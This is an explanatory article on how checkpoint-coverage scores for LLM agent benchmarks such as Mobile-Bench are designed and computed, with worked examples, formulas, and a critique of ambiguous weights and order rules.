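# Checkpoint scoring for LLM agents: package, key-phrase and API checks and how they are combined

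## What a checkpoint score measures

Checkpoint scoring measures how much of a multi-step task an AI agent got through. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that carries out a task by acting on software one step at a time, with actions such as tapping buttons on a phone, typing into a form or sending a command to an application. Before the run, the test's designers write down some conditions, called checkpoints, that the agent should meet on the way, such as opening the right application or entering the right city. After the run, a program looks for the checkpoints in the list of what the agent did, and the share it finds is the checkpoint coverage. The best-known form comes from *Mobile-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with rules for scoring them) for agents that operate Android phones.

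### The action history

One of the Mobile-Bench tasks is to find air tickets from Beijing to Shanghai for 12 December. The agent works on it in a loop. Software gives the model a text version of the phone's screen, including the visible buttons and fields and their labels. The model picks one action, which can be a tap, a scroll, some typing or a command. The phone carries out the action, and the software adds it to a list, noting any failure. The model then gets the new screen and the list, writes a short summary of progress and decides whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the loop repeats. Mobile-Bench allows up to 10 steps for the simplest tasks and 50 for the longest. Many newer agents use the same loop but get screenshots instead of text.

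The running list is the action history, which many researchers call the trajectory. Deng and colleagues print the history of one run at the ticket task, in the Chinese travel application Ctrip. Put into plain words, it has eight entries:

1. Send the command that opens Ctrip's flight-search page (successful).
2. Tap "air ticket".
3. Tap the departure city, which reads "Chengdu".
4. Replace it with "Beijing".
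5. Tap the destination, which reads "Chongqing".
6. Replace it with "Shanghai".
7. Replace the date "January 25th" with "December 12th" (failed: invalid element).
8. Tap "search".

The six checkpoints for this task are the Ctrip application, the command in the first entry, and the phrases "air ticket", "Beijing", "Shanghai" and "December 12th". The run met all of them except the date, so its coverage is 5/6. The date does appear in the history, but only in an action that failed, and the scorer counts only actions that succeeded. The agent then tapped "search" anyway, presumably with 25 January still in the date field, so a user would have been looking at flights for the wrong day. The score fairly reflects how much of the work got done, but not how useful the result was.

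### Why not just pass or fail?

The pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes, works well enough for short tasks but hides partial progress on long ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 desktop-computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Pass-or-fail scoring would give a zero both to an agent that makes no headway on such a task and to one that does nearly all of it but misses a final verification. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore uses an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

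The benchmark has two scores. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that a run satisfies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary accuracy of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. By late November 2026, the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev showed Claude Opus 5 at 31.4% and 68.3%, in a run by the company Snorkel AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9%, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that last run. The gap between the two scores was 34 points in June and 36 or 37 in the later runs, so it has not shrunk as agents have improved. Binary accuracy alone therefore leaves out much of what even the strongest current agents do.

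Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but then fails to process the refund. This agent is clearly better than one that fails at once, and a developer trying to improve an agent needs to know which of the two they have.

### Why not compare every step?

At the other extreme, a scorer can use a recording of one person performing the task as the answer key and count any departure from it as an error. This method is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat the test exactly because the agent sees only recorded screens. However, it unfairly penalizes agents that complete the task another way. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight, where a user might tap a search button, type the destination into the search bar or follow a shortcut for exploring trips. All of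 these are acceptable, but a single recording contains only one of them.

Im and colleagues had annotators mark the valid actions at each step of 508 tasks in 66 mobile applications, and found an average of 2.95 per step. They then scored one agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in several ways on the same set of Android tasks. Human judges who reviewed its full runs on a live device put its success rate at 32.3%. Scoring against a single recorded path gave 16.2%, about half the human figure, while automated checks on the state of the live application gave 30.6%.

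High scores on a recorded path are suspect too. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mobile-Bench-v2* that an agent may score well simply because its habits match the preferences of the people who made the recording. Anthropic reports from its own work that tests requiring specific tool calls in a set order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of.

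Checkpoints are a compromise in which the test-writer picks the few things that any sensible route should include and leaves the rest open. For example, any search for flights from Beijing to Shanghai has to include both cities, whichever screen the agent enters them on. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lists several benchmarks that use some version of this idea, including AgentBoard, which has hand-written subgoals; WebCanvas, which scores key states during web browsing; and Mind2Web 2, which scores long web searches against a tree of task-specific criteria.

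Checking the state of the application itself takes a lot of work. Im and colleagues took their Android tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, which uses such checks, and counted 17,458 lines of code behind the checks for its 116 tasks, about 150 per task. An update to an application can also break a check without anyone noticing. Searching an action history for words is far less work, which is a large part of the appeal of the Mobile-Bench scheme.

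### Process and outcome

A checkpoint score can measure an agent's process or its result. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. When an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *OSWorld 2.0* applies its checkpoints to the outcome, in no fixed order, so that different routes can earn the same credit. Mobile-Bench coverage is a process score because its checkpoints apply to the action history. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that this makes the quality of the final result hard to assess.

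Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that in critical applications an agent's process is worth scoring even when the user wants only the result, because a correct answer can hide skipped steps or tool use that never took place. They wrote checklists of the steps an agent should take and had a language model mark each agent's record against them. One task was to add up the points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a particular race. An agent running on GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for process, because it did the sum without the code tool that the checklist required. One running on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps more faithfully and scored 97, but gave a wrong answer.

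This is a single question from a small study, so it can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen. But it shows that process and outcome scores can rank two agents in opposite orders, so a high score of one kind can't be used as a substitute for the other.

### Mobile-Bench

Researchers at Xiaomi's AI lab, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and Renmin University of China presented Mobile-Bench at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Setting a phone alarm for half past seven takes four steps on the screen but only one through an API (application programming interface), a command that an application or the operating system accepts from other programs. Voice assistants already use such commands, but one command is seldom enough for a complicated or vague request. Deng and colleagues therefore built a test platform on which the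 agent can choose, at every step, between acting on the screen and issuing a command. They collected 103 usable APIs and 29 applications.

An agent can set the alarm by command or by tapping, and its history shows only the method it used. The score has to cover both methods, because a scorer that checked only for taps would give no credit to an agent that used the faster command.

The benchmark has 832 tasks in three groups:

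- 332 tasks involve one application and one thing to do, such as opening the map. They come from real requests to the voice assistant on people's phones.
- 300 tasks involve one application and several things to do, such as opening the map and navigating to the Eiffel Tower. Some are real requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote others.
- 200 tasks involve several applications, such as searching for the latest technology news and sharing it with friends. GPT-4 composed these from random samples of six applications, with instructions to use two to four of them.

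The researchers left out anything that involved payments or private information. Every task starts from the phone's home screen, and the request does not have to name an app, so finding the right one is part of the test.

A package check tests whether the agent used the right application, which Android identifies by a unique package name (Ctrip's is ctrip.android.view). A key-phrase check tests whether a given word or phrase, normally one from the request, appears in the agent's successful actions. An API check tests whether the agent issued a given command. About half of the benchmark's checks are key-phrase checks, so scores depend a good deal on which phrases the test-writer chooses.

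The scheme also combines items in three ways. A sequential check lists items meant to be met in order and gives credit for each one met. A conjunctive check scores 1 if the agent meets every item in a set and 0 otherwise. A disjunctive check scores 1 if the agent meets any item in the set, which is useful when, for example, either of two travel applications would do.

The score still depends partly on the route the agent takes. If the agent in the ticket task had opened Ctrip by tapping its icon, it would have lost the point for the command, even if it did everything else well. On live phones, updates to the apps and operating system also make step-by-step scores fluctuate. Xu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original, therefore moved the 2025 successor to stored screens but kept the credit for key points along the way.

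### Where the name comes from

Deng and colleagues say that they took the idea from automated software testing, which is where the term "coverage" comes from. Code coverage is the percentage of a program's source code that a set of tests runs. If the tests run 80 lines out of 100, coverage is 80%. It doesn't measure whether the program gave the right answers, and checkpoint coverage has the same limitation. Low code coverage is a fault in the tests, which have left some of the program untried, whereas low checkpoint coverage is meant to indicate a fault in the agent. That judgment is fair only if the checkpoints were good ones.

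For "CheckPoint coverage", the Mobile-Bench paper cites a 2018 journal article by the computer scientists Noor Bajunaid and Daniel Menascé, apparently confusing two meanings of "checkpoint". The article is about saving a program's state at intervals so that the program can resume from the last save after a crash. Researchers in that field don't check whether a program did the right thing. Their open question is how often to save. For example, an earlier paper by Bajunaid and Menascé, *Analytic Models of Checkpointing for Concurrent Component-Based Software Systems* (2017), calculates that a program running alone should save about every 10 units of time if it fails about once every 200 units and needs a quarter of a unit to save.

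A more likely origin is automated testing of user interfaces. Micro Focus' *Checkpoints in GUI Testing*, a manual page for a commercial testing tool, describes a checkpoint as a step that compares an on-screen object's current value with the value the tester expects, and fails if they differ. *Checkpoints in Automation Testing* (2013), a blog tutorial for the rival tool TestComplete, defines the word in nearly the same way. Mobile-Bench does not cite this tradition, so the connection is a guess, though the benchmark's first test data did come from automated software tests.

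In interface testing, a checkpoint tests the state of the application, such as whether the date field now reads 12 December. A Mobile-Bench checkpoint tests the record of the agent's actions, such as whether "December 12th" occurs in a successful action. The two usually agree, but they differ when an agent types the right date and later overwrites it, or reaches the right date by tapping a calendar square labelled only "12".

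## Writing the checks for a task

Writing the checks for a task takes five steps: fixing the task itself, naming the acceptable applications, choosing the key phrases, listing the commands and marking how the items combine. Test case 3 of Mobile-Bench shows what comes out at the end. The user wants to book a flight from Beijing to Shanghai "next Friday" and asks whether there are any recommended flights. With plain words in place of the code, the checks are:

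- Package: Amap & (Ctrip Travel | Qunar)
- Key phrase: [flight, Beijing, Shanghai, next Friday]
- API: open Amap; open Amap's route planner with Shanghai as the destination

Amap is a map application, and Ctrip and Qunar are travel applications. An ampersand means the run must include the items on both sides, a vertical bar means either will do, and square brackets hold an ordered list. The package check therefore passes if the agent used Amap and at least one of the two travel applications. Deng and colleagues use this case to illustrate their format, but test-writers can also learn from its several faults.

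### Fixing the task

A check is fair only if every agent faces the same task. Deng and colleagues load the same saved snapshot of an emulated phone before each run, and they log in to every application beforehand. According to their setup guide on Hugging Face, the phone also needs at least three contacts and three photos, along with text messages, diary entries and memos. Otherwise an agent may fail a task because what it is looking for doesn't exist. They also warn that application versions can affect the results, so a test-writer should record them.

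The request must be written with the same care. "Next Friday" falls on a different date each week, so a fixed date in the checks would soon be wrong. The ticket task described earlier avoids this by giving a date, 12 December. Test case 3 also leaves it unclear where the task ends. The user wants to book a flight, but Deng and colleagues left out all tasks that involve payment, so the agent should presumably stop once it has found suitable flights.

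Deng and colleagues trace many of the poor checks in their data to inaccurate descriptions of the applications and to ambiguous requests. For example, when asked to help find pictures related to Beijing, most people would use a search engine or a map application, but a language model may search the phone's photo gallery because of the word "pictures" and find nothing. Some requests are deliberately vague because choosing the application is part of the test, but they should still make clear what counts as finished. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that gather and organize information on the web, sets a sensible standard that a detail-oriented person should be able to complete the task without further instructions.

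### Naming the applications

A package check detects whether the agent worked in the right application. To write one, the test-writer only has to look up the package name. The check is also robust, because every successful tap on a Ctrip screen leaves ctrip.android.view in the action history, whatever the button's label.

The package check misses everything that happens inside the application. An agent that opens Ctrip, taps one button and stops will pass. An agent that opens three irrelevant applications first will also pass, because the scorer only looks for the names on its list.

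The main difficulty is deciding which applications to accept. An airline's own application would be acceptable for test case 3, for example, but a list of every suitable application in the world would be too long to write. Mobile-Bench keeps the problem manageable by covering only 29 applications.

The requirement to use Amap is harder to defend. Nothing in the request calls for a map, so an agent that finds good flights in Ctrip has done what the user wanted and still fails the package check. The requirement probably arose because GPT-4 had to include at least two applications in every multi-application task, and a map is an easy second one to add. A test-writer can catch such mistakes by asking, for each required application, which words in the request make it necessary.

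### Choosing the key phrases

A key-phrase check detects whether the agent tapped or typed something specific. To write one, the test-writer marks the words in the request that any successful run has to involve, which takes no technical knowledge. These checks cover most of the details of what the user wanted. The package check in test case 3, for example, would be the same for a flight between any two cities, so it takes key-phrase checks to test for the right ones.

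However, a phrase check doesn't test what role the phrase played. An agent that searched for flights from Shanghai to Beijing would have both city names in its history. The check also depends on the agent and the test-writer using the same words. An agent normally enters a date by picking it from a calendar, so a perfect run of test case 3 might never contain the words "next Friday".

The four phrases also don't test whether the agent recommended any flights, although the user asked about recommended flights. The test-writer couldn't have added a phrase for this, because nobody knows in advance which flights will be on offer. Phrases taken from the request can test only what the agent entered into the application, not whether it made good use of the results.

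### Listing the commands

An API check is the most precise of the three kinds, since the agent either issued the command or did not, but it takes by far the most work to write. Deng and colleagues took apart each application's program files to find the commands it accepts from outside. The descriptions they recovered were less detailed than a developer's manual, so they tried the commands one by one through Android Debug Bridge, a standard tool for controlling a phone from a computer.

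The resulting 103 commands are spread unevenly across applications. Eight practical tools, many of them built into the phone, account for 38 commands, while the one social application has three. A test-writer who wants to cover other applications has to repeat the process.

The check misses the same result when an agent reaches it by tapping. In test case 3, both commands concern Amap, so an agent that works only in Ctrip fails both. The problem is widespread, because 85% of Mobile-Bench's single-application tasks and all of its multi-application tasks involve commands. When Deng and colleagues took the commands away from an agent running on GPT-4, its pass rate on multi-application tasks fell from 26.5% to 9.5%, and its checkpoint coverage fell from 53.0% to 31.7%. The fall in the pass rate suggests that the agent did get worse, but part of the fall in coverage may be an artefact, because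 an agent without commands cannot pass a check for one.

A command check makes sense when the task tests whether the agent uses the command. When only the result matters, the test-writer would want to accept either the command or the equivalent taps. Mobile-Bench's format can't directly express an either-or condition like this because it keeps the three kinds of check in separate lists.

### Marking the logic

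The last step is to decide how the items combine. An ampersand is right only if a run that lacks one of the items has failed at something, which is not true of Amap. A vertical bar suits interchangeable applications and different names for the same thing. Another Mobile-Bench task is to play recent items from the listening history in Himalaya, an audio application, and its key-phrase check is "Playing history" | "history". The button is labelled "history", so a check with only the first phrase would have failed a correct run.

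Deciding which milestones must come in order takes more thought. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 571 long phone tasks, separates milestones that have to be reached in order from those that don't. An agent has to check a schedule before it can notify someone about it, but it can filter products by price and by brand in either order. By this standard, the brackets in test case 3 suggest an order that the task doesn't have, since a user can choose the date before the cities.

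Only ordered lists are scored item by item, so a test-writer who wants to give partial credit for four unordered phrases has to write them as an ordered list.

### The instructions to GPT-4

Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write some of these checks. They gave it a description of one or more applications and a list of the available commands, with an explanation of what each does and what information it needs. They asked it to invent five requests for a single application, or three for a combination, and to write the checks for each request at the same time.

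The instructions define a key phrase as the main thing that the agent will tap or type. It should be a noun from the request and as short as possible. GPT-4 was to separate synonyms with a vertical bar, join texts that must all appear with an ampersand, and put ordered items in square brackets. It could leave the list of commands empty.

Some of these rules conflict. A phrase taken from the request will rarely match the synonym that the application's designers chose for a button. "Next Friday" is a poor check precisely because it follows the rule about taking words from the request. Writing the request and the checks together is also risky, because anything a model omits when planning the task is likely to be missing from the checks too.

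In the finished benchmark, 49% of the checks are key-phrase checks, 29% are API checks and 21% are package checks. Key-phrase checks take the least work to write for a new request, and they are the most sensitive to differences in wording.

### How good were the machine-written checks?

To test data quality, Deng and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from each of the benchmark's three groups and compared the checks generated from instructions with checks written by people. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

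| | One application, one thing to do | One application, several things to do | Several applications | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written checks | 395 | 546 | 513 | 1,454 |
| Human-written checks | 412 | 598 | 623 | 1,633 |
| Checks on both lists | 372 | 466 | 412 | 1,250 |
| Shared, as a fraction of the machine's list | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Shared, as a fraction of the human list | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

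Deng and colleagues report the overlap as 0.86, which is the share of checks on the machine's list that people also wanted. A low value would mean that the list has many needless requirements, such as the map in test case 3, and that agents lose credit for ignoring them.

Dividing by the number of checks in the human list instead gives the share of the checks people thought necessary that the machine's list also covers. This share is 0.77 overall, but only 0.66 for tasks with several applications, where the machine left out 211 of the 623 human checks. An agent can skip those parts of the task without losing any credit. The published formula doesn't measure whether a list is complete, since a list with one obvious check would score 1.0 while testing almost nothing.

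The multi-application column is also the best guide to GPT-4's ability, because GPT-4 wrote all of those tasks, whereas those in the first column come from real requests. A gap of a third is large enough to matter, even though the human lists aren't a perfect standard. Two people would not write identical lists, and some of the 211 missing checks may have been unnecessary.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) reports a more recent result with the same limitation. Human experts gave machine-written milestones an average of 4.42 out of 5, based on whether the things described existed on the screen, whether the order was workable and whether the level of detail was right. These criteria assess only the milestones on the list, so a list that left out half of the task could still score well.

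Omissions remain a problem with newer models. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied lists of criteria for judging chatbot answers. Five methods of generating lists recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. The matching was strict and chatbot answers are not phone tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Mobile-Bench's. When seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, picked the better of two answers, their accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human lists than with their own.

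One request was for a program that converts every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human-written list gave credit for admitting this and handling a defined subset. The model's list required particular programming tools that the user had never mentioned. As with the map in test case 3, the model had written its own solution into the requirements.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses models to find what a list has left out. One model breaks the request into single requirements and marks which ones the list covers. Another writes an answer designed to satisfy every item on the list, and a reviewer model that sees only the request and the answer notes what is still missing. Those gaps become new items. Together with steps for choosing and pruning criteria, this produced scores 9% closer to those from expert-written lists than the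 best rival method did.

Similarly, a test-writer can imagine the least an agent could do on a task and still pass every check, then consider whether a user would be happy with the result. In test case 3, an agent could pass every check by opening the map and its route planner, entering the flight details in Ctrip and stopping before it looked at any flights.

*OSWorld 2.0* looks for such loopholes by hand and with agents. Two people complete each task and check whether the checkpoints cover the main work with balanced weights, and then several strong agents attempt it. In one example, the user wants the shortest walking route but the scorer checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would also earn the credit.

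### Starting from a published solution

A test-writer can get a task's necessary steps from someone who has already done it. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* for DeepRed, a benchmark of ten computer-security exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Enthusiasts publish step-by-step solutions to such exercises, and the researchers turned each solution into a series of checkpoints by hand.

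The checkpoints are results that an observer can recognize in the record, such as identifying a service running on the target, recovering a password or gaining administrator access. They don't specify which tool the agent should use, unlike a Mobile-Bench API check, which gives credit for one particular command.

The checkpoints were clear enough for people to apply consistently. Four raters marked 60 runs, with two raters per run, and their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This result does not show that they would have chosen the same checkpoints. Raters often needed several hours per run while they learned an exercise, and later took less than an hour. Marking also required knowledge of computer security.

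Checks based on a published solution have the same gaps as the solution. Its author may skip a step that seemed obvious, fold several actions into one sentence or describe only one of several solution paths. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose exercises with a single solution path, and they recommend a separate series of checkpoints for each path when an exercise has more than one. They filtered known solutions out of the agents' web searches but acknowledge that models may still have seen them in training.

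Recording several solutions to an everyday phone task takes little time. *MobiFlow* (2026) merges recordings of people doing the same task into one map of acceptable routes. Seven recordings were enough to cover all the valid routes for posting a comment on the Chinese social network Weibo, and the whole process, including a manual check, took under ten minutes. It would be impossible to do this as quickly for a security exercise that takes an expert hours.

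### Letting a model draft under human rules

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* divides the work differently. People write a set of rules once, and a model applies them to every task. The method was developed on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that already had verifiers, programs that decide whether an agent has completed the task. It works as follows:

1. People specify how to word a checklist item, what evidence must support it and when to reject it.
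2. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the task's instructions and its verifier and drafts a checklist. It doesn't see any agent's run or a model solution, so it can't tailor the items to one way of doing the task.
3. The model attaches an exact quotation from the instructions to each item. It also states whether an existing test in the verifier covers the item, whether someone could write such a test, or whether the item needs a judgment.
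4. A simple program confirms that the quotation really appears in the instructions, that any test the item refers to exists, and that the item states a requirement and doesn't just copy the test's code. People review the failures, and the model tries again.
5. The checklist is now frozen, and every agent faces the same one.
6. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the record of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Only file contents and the output of tools count as evidence, not the agent's own claims. The score is the number of "yes" marks divided by the number of "yes" and "no" marks.

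A final step can add the verifier's result as one more item. In one run, the record seemed to satisfy all nine items, but the verifier rejected the saved file, so the score became nine out of ten.

The 87 tasks produced 713 items, between 4 and 15 per task with a median of 8. Existing tests covered 82% of them, and only 3% needed a judgment. For 20 further tasks, the model drafted 214 items, and all of them passed the automatic checks in step 4. Passing means that each item has a source in the instructions, but the checklist may still be incomplete. A requirement missing from both the instructions and the verifier will probably be missing from the checklist too.

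The researchers used the method to find out whether agents benefit from skills, which are written know-how that an agent can consult while it works. They compared 1,946 pairs of runs with the same task, model and surrounding software, where only one of the two agents had the skill. Both agents failed in 879 pairs, so a pass rate would show no difference between them. But the checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs, and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

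The checklists clearly pick up differences that pass-or-fail scoring hides, but it is less certain that the skills caused them. Two runs by the same agent will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed, and this chance variation would also produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. Repeated runs without the skill would show how much of the effect is real.

The method also can't simply be applied to Mobile-Bench, because most of the method's items rely on existing tests, and commercial phone applications seldom come with any.

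### How many checks, and how fine?

Benchmarks differ widely in the number of checks per task. In the sample of 300 Mobile-Bench tasks, machine-written checks averaged 4.8 per task and human-written checks 5.4. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses three to five, to allow useful diagnosis without needless complexity. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model splits each desktop task into subgoals, which people then inspect and correct, giving an average of 9.2. *OSWorld 2.0* has an unusually high average of 27, but its tasks are also much longer than usual.

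More checks show more precisely where an agent stopped, and they make the score less sensitive to any single mistake by the test-writer. With five equally weighted checks, one bad check can change a task's score by 20 points; with 27, it can change the score by less than 4. But if a tenth of all checks wrongly deny credit, a perfect agent will lose about a tenth of its score on average, however many checks there are.

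The quality of the criteria therefore matters more than their number. Zhang and colleagues found that giving Gemini 3 Flash eight human-written criteria instead of two raised its accuracy in judging answers from 75% to 85%, while generating more machine-written lists made almost no difference. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend using the fewest criteria that are sufficient and leaving out any so basic that every current model would pass.

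Uneven detail also distorts the score. If a test-writer splits one part of a task into five checks and gives another part only one, the first part counts five times as much, even though nobody chose that weighting. Test case 3 has eight checks: two for applications, four for phrases and two for commands. Three of the eight concern the map.

*StructAgent* (2026), which describes software that helps agents keep track of long tasks, gives a useful rule for choosing the level of detail. A step is worth checking if undoing it would force the agent to redo other work. This rule includes entering the destination city, because the wrong city makes the whole search useless, but excludes closing an advertisement. Cao and colleagues add that a milestone should be closely related to the task and unlikely to be affected by later changes to the page.

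Under these rules, the request in test case 3 could be to find the cheapest direct flight from Beijing to Shanghai on 12 December and report its price. The package check would accept either travel application, the map and its two commands would be removed, and the key phrases would be the two cities and the date. That leaves four checks on the agent's search. A fifth should test whether the agent reported the right price, but no phrase written in advance can do that because fares change from day to day.

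## Scoring ordered, all-required and any-of checks

A program compares the checks with the action history and computes a score from the matches. Mobile-Bench has separate formulas for ordered, all-required and any-of checks, but they leave several choices open. Depending on those choices, the same run can score a third or nearly two thirds.

### The three formulas

The sequential check gives credit for each item found:

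score = |SC ∩ AH| / |SC|

The score is |SC ∩ AH| / |SC|, the number of items in the sequential check (SC) that also appear in the action history (AH), divided by the number of items in the check. Deng and colleagues print the formula as a sum of text strings, which has no obvious meaning, but their worked example counts items.

The conjunctive check has a set of items CC, all of them required:

score = 1 if every item in CC appears in AH, and 0 otherwise

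The disjunctive check has a set of items DC, any of which will do:

score = 1 if at least one item in DC appears in AH, and 0 otherwise

A run that contains three of four listed phrases scores 0.75 if the list is sequential, 0 if it is conjunctive and 1 if it is disjunctive. The three formulas always agree when the list has only one item.

### Two levels, and only successful actions

Mobile-Bench reports coverage at two levels. Level 1 counts only packages, to measure whether the agent used the right applications. Level 2 also counts key phrases and commands, to measure whether the agent followed the expected path.

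Test case 17, the air-ticket search in Ctrip, shows how the counting works. Entry numbers refer to the eight-step history given earlier.

| Kind | Checkpoint | Where the history contains it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Ctrip | Every successful action in the application | 1 |
| Key phrase | air ticket | Entry 2 | 1 |
| Key phrase | Beijing | Entry 4 | 1 |
| Key phrase | Shanghai | Entry 6 | 1 |
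| Key phrase | December 12th | Only entry 7, which failed | 0 |
| API | Open the flight-search page | Entry 1 | 1 |

The level 1 score is 1/1 and the level 2 score is 5/6.

A program that ignored the failure in entry 7 would find "December 12th" there and award 6/6. The simplest safeguard is to delete every failed entry before matching. If the agent retries and succeeds, the new entry counts toward the score.

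"Successful" means only that the phone carried out the action. A tap on the wrong button is successful in this sense.

An agent can score higher at level 2 than at level 1. In the 2024 results, an agent running on GPT-4 scored 81.6% at level 1 and 83.8% at level 2 on the simplest tasks, but 61.3% and 53.0% on tasks with several applications. An agent in the wrong application fails the package check but can still tap or type some of the right phrases.

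### The missing weights

Deng and colleagues define the final coverage rate as a weighted sum of three scores. These are the sequential, conjunctive and disjunctive scores in the main text, but they seem to be the package, phrase and command scores in an appendix. Neither the paper nor the setup guide on Hugging Face gives the weights, and the worked example simply counts items.

The weights make a real difference. Here are three reasonable ways to score the air-ticket run:

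- **Every item counts equally:** 5/6 = 0.83.
- **Every kind of check counts equally:** (1 + 3/4 + 1) / 3 = 0.92.
- **Each kind counts in proportion to its share of the dataset:** 0.212 × 1 + 0.493 × 3/4 + 0.294 × 1 = 0.88.

The weights can also change which of two runs scores higher. Suppose a second agent opens Ctrip by tapping its icon and then enters everything correctly, including the date, so that it misses only the command. If every item counts equally, both agents score 0.83. If every kind of check counts equally, the second agent falls to 0.67 and the first rises to 0.92, because the task's only command then counts as much as its four phrases together. The second agent would then score 0.25 lower, even though it searched for the right day and the first agent didn't.

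*Interlock* (2026), which deals with agents on long tasks, avoids this uncertainty by stating the weights in its formula. It sorts the criteria into groups and takes a weighted average of the group scores. It also excludes any required change that was already in place before the agent started, so an agent can't earn credit for doing nothing.

A test-writer with no reason to favour one kind of check should count items equally and also report the three kinds separately, so that readers can apply other weights.

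### Conditions inside conditions

A check can combine all-required and any-of logic. The package check in test case 3 is Amap & (Ctrip | Qunar), which requires the map application and either of the two travel applications. An agent that opens only Ctrip satisfies the part in parentheses but not the Amap requirement. Its score is 0 if the ampersand makes the whole expression a conjunctive check, or 1/2 if the scorer counts the two required parts separately.

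The paper by Deng and colleagues supports both readings. Its caption to the test case describes a single check that passes or fails, while its definition of level 1 refers to the number of correct packages. The results suggest that level 1 counts correct packages. If each of the 200 multi-application tasks scored 0 or 1, the average would be a multiple of 0.5%. All four pass rates for these tasks are multiples of 0.5%, but none of the four level 1 scores is (GPT-4's is 61.34%). Some tasks must therefore have earned partial credit for their packages, unless the researchers averaged the scores in some other way they don't describe.

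This ambiguity and the missing weights allow a wide range of scores. Suppose the agent that opened only Ctrip also passed all four phrase checks in test case 3 but neither of the two command checks, which both concern Amap. If all eight checks count equally, it scores 5/8, or 0.63. If the three kinds of check count equally, it scores 0.50 with partial credit for packages and 0.33 without it.

A nested check needs a written rule that turns each set of parentheses into one number, working from the inside outwards. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses a rule called gate-then-average. The test-writer arranges the criteria in a tree and marks some of them as critical. A branch scores 0 if any of its critical criteria fails, and otherwise scores the average of its non-critical ones. In a furniture-shopping task, for example, the budget is critical and the five requested pieces are non-critical. An agent that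 finds four suitable pieces within the budget gets 4/5, and one that finds all five but overspends gets 0.

This rule is clear but severe. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, modifies it so that meaningful progress earns credit. In one task, the agent has to add a circle to a diagram, position it correctly and update a related chart. An agent that only adds the circle still gets partial credit.

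Gating makes sense when a failure makes the rest worthless to the user. A shopping list slightly over budget may still be useful, so even the furniture example is debatable.

### Scoring the order

Despite its name, the sequential check doesn't test order. A set has no order, so |SC ∩ AH| is the same whichever item the agent reached first. This is convenient for a test-writer who uses an ordered list only to get partial credit for unordered phrases. But the formula can't detect an agent that does things in the wrong order, and scores will change if someone later revises the program to test order, as the name implies.

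Suppose the list is [air ticket, Beijing, Shanghai, December 12th] and an agent enters all four items, but enters Shanghai before Beijing. At least four scoring rules are possible.

**Set counting** is the published formula:

1. Search the successful actions for each phrase on the list.
2. Divide the number found by the length of the list.

The agent gets 4/4, or 1.

**Longest common subsequence** gives credit for the largest group of phrases that are in the right order relative to one another:

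1. Write down the phrases in the order in which the agent reached them.
2. Find the longest series that appears in the same order in both lists, skipping items where necessary.
3. Divide its length by the length of the original list.

A program can do the second step by filling in a grid with a row for each listed phrase and a column for each phrase in the history. If a cell's row and column have the same phrase, its value is one more than that of the cell diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, its value is the larger of the values directly above and to the left. Cells outside the grid count as 0.

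| | air ticket | Shanghai | Beijing | December 12th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **air ticket** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Beijing** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Shanghai** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **December 12th** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right corner shows that three phrases can be matched in order, for example "air ticket", "Beijing" and "December 12th", so the score is 3/4.

**In-order matching that stops at the first gap** works through the list from the top:

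1. Search the history from the beginning for the first phrase.
2. From just after that point, search for the next phrase.
3. Continue until a phrase is missing from the rest of the history, then stop.
4. Divide the number found by the length of the list.

The program finds "air ticket" and then "Beijing". "Shanghai" doesn't appear after "Beijing", so the program stops without checking for the date. The score is 2/4, or 0.5.

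**All-or-nothing matching** follows the same procedure but gives 1 only if the program reaches the end of the list. The agent gets 0.

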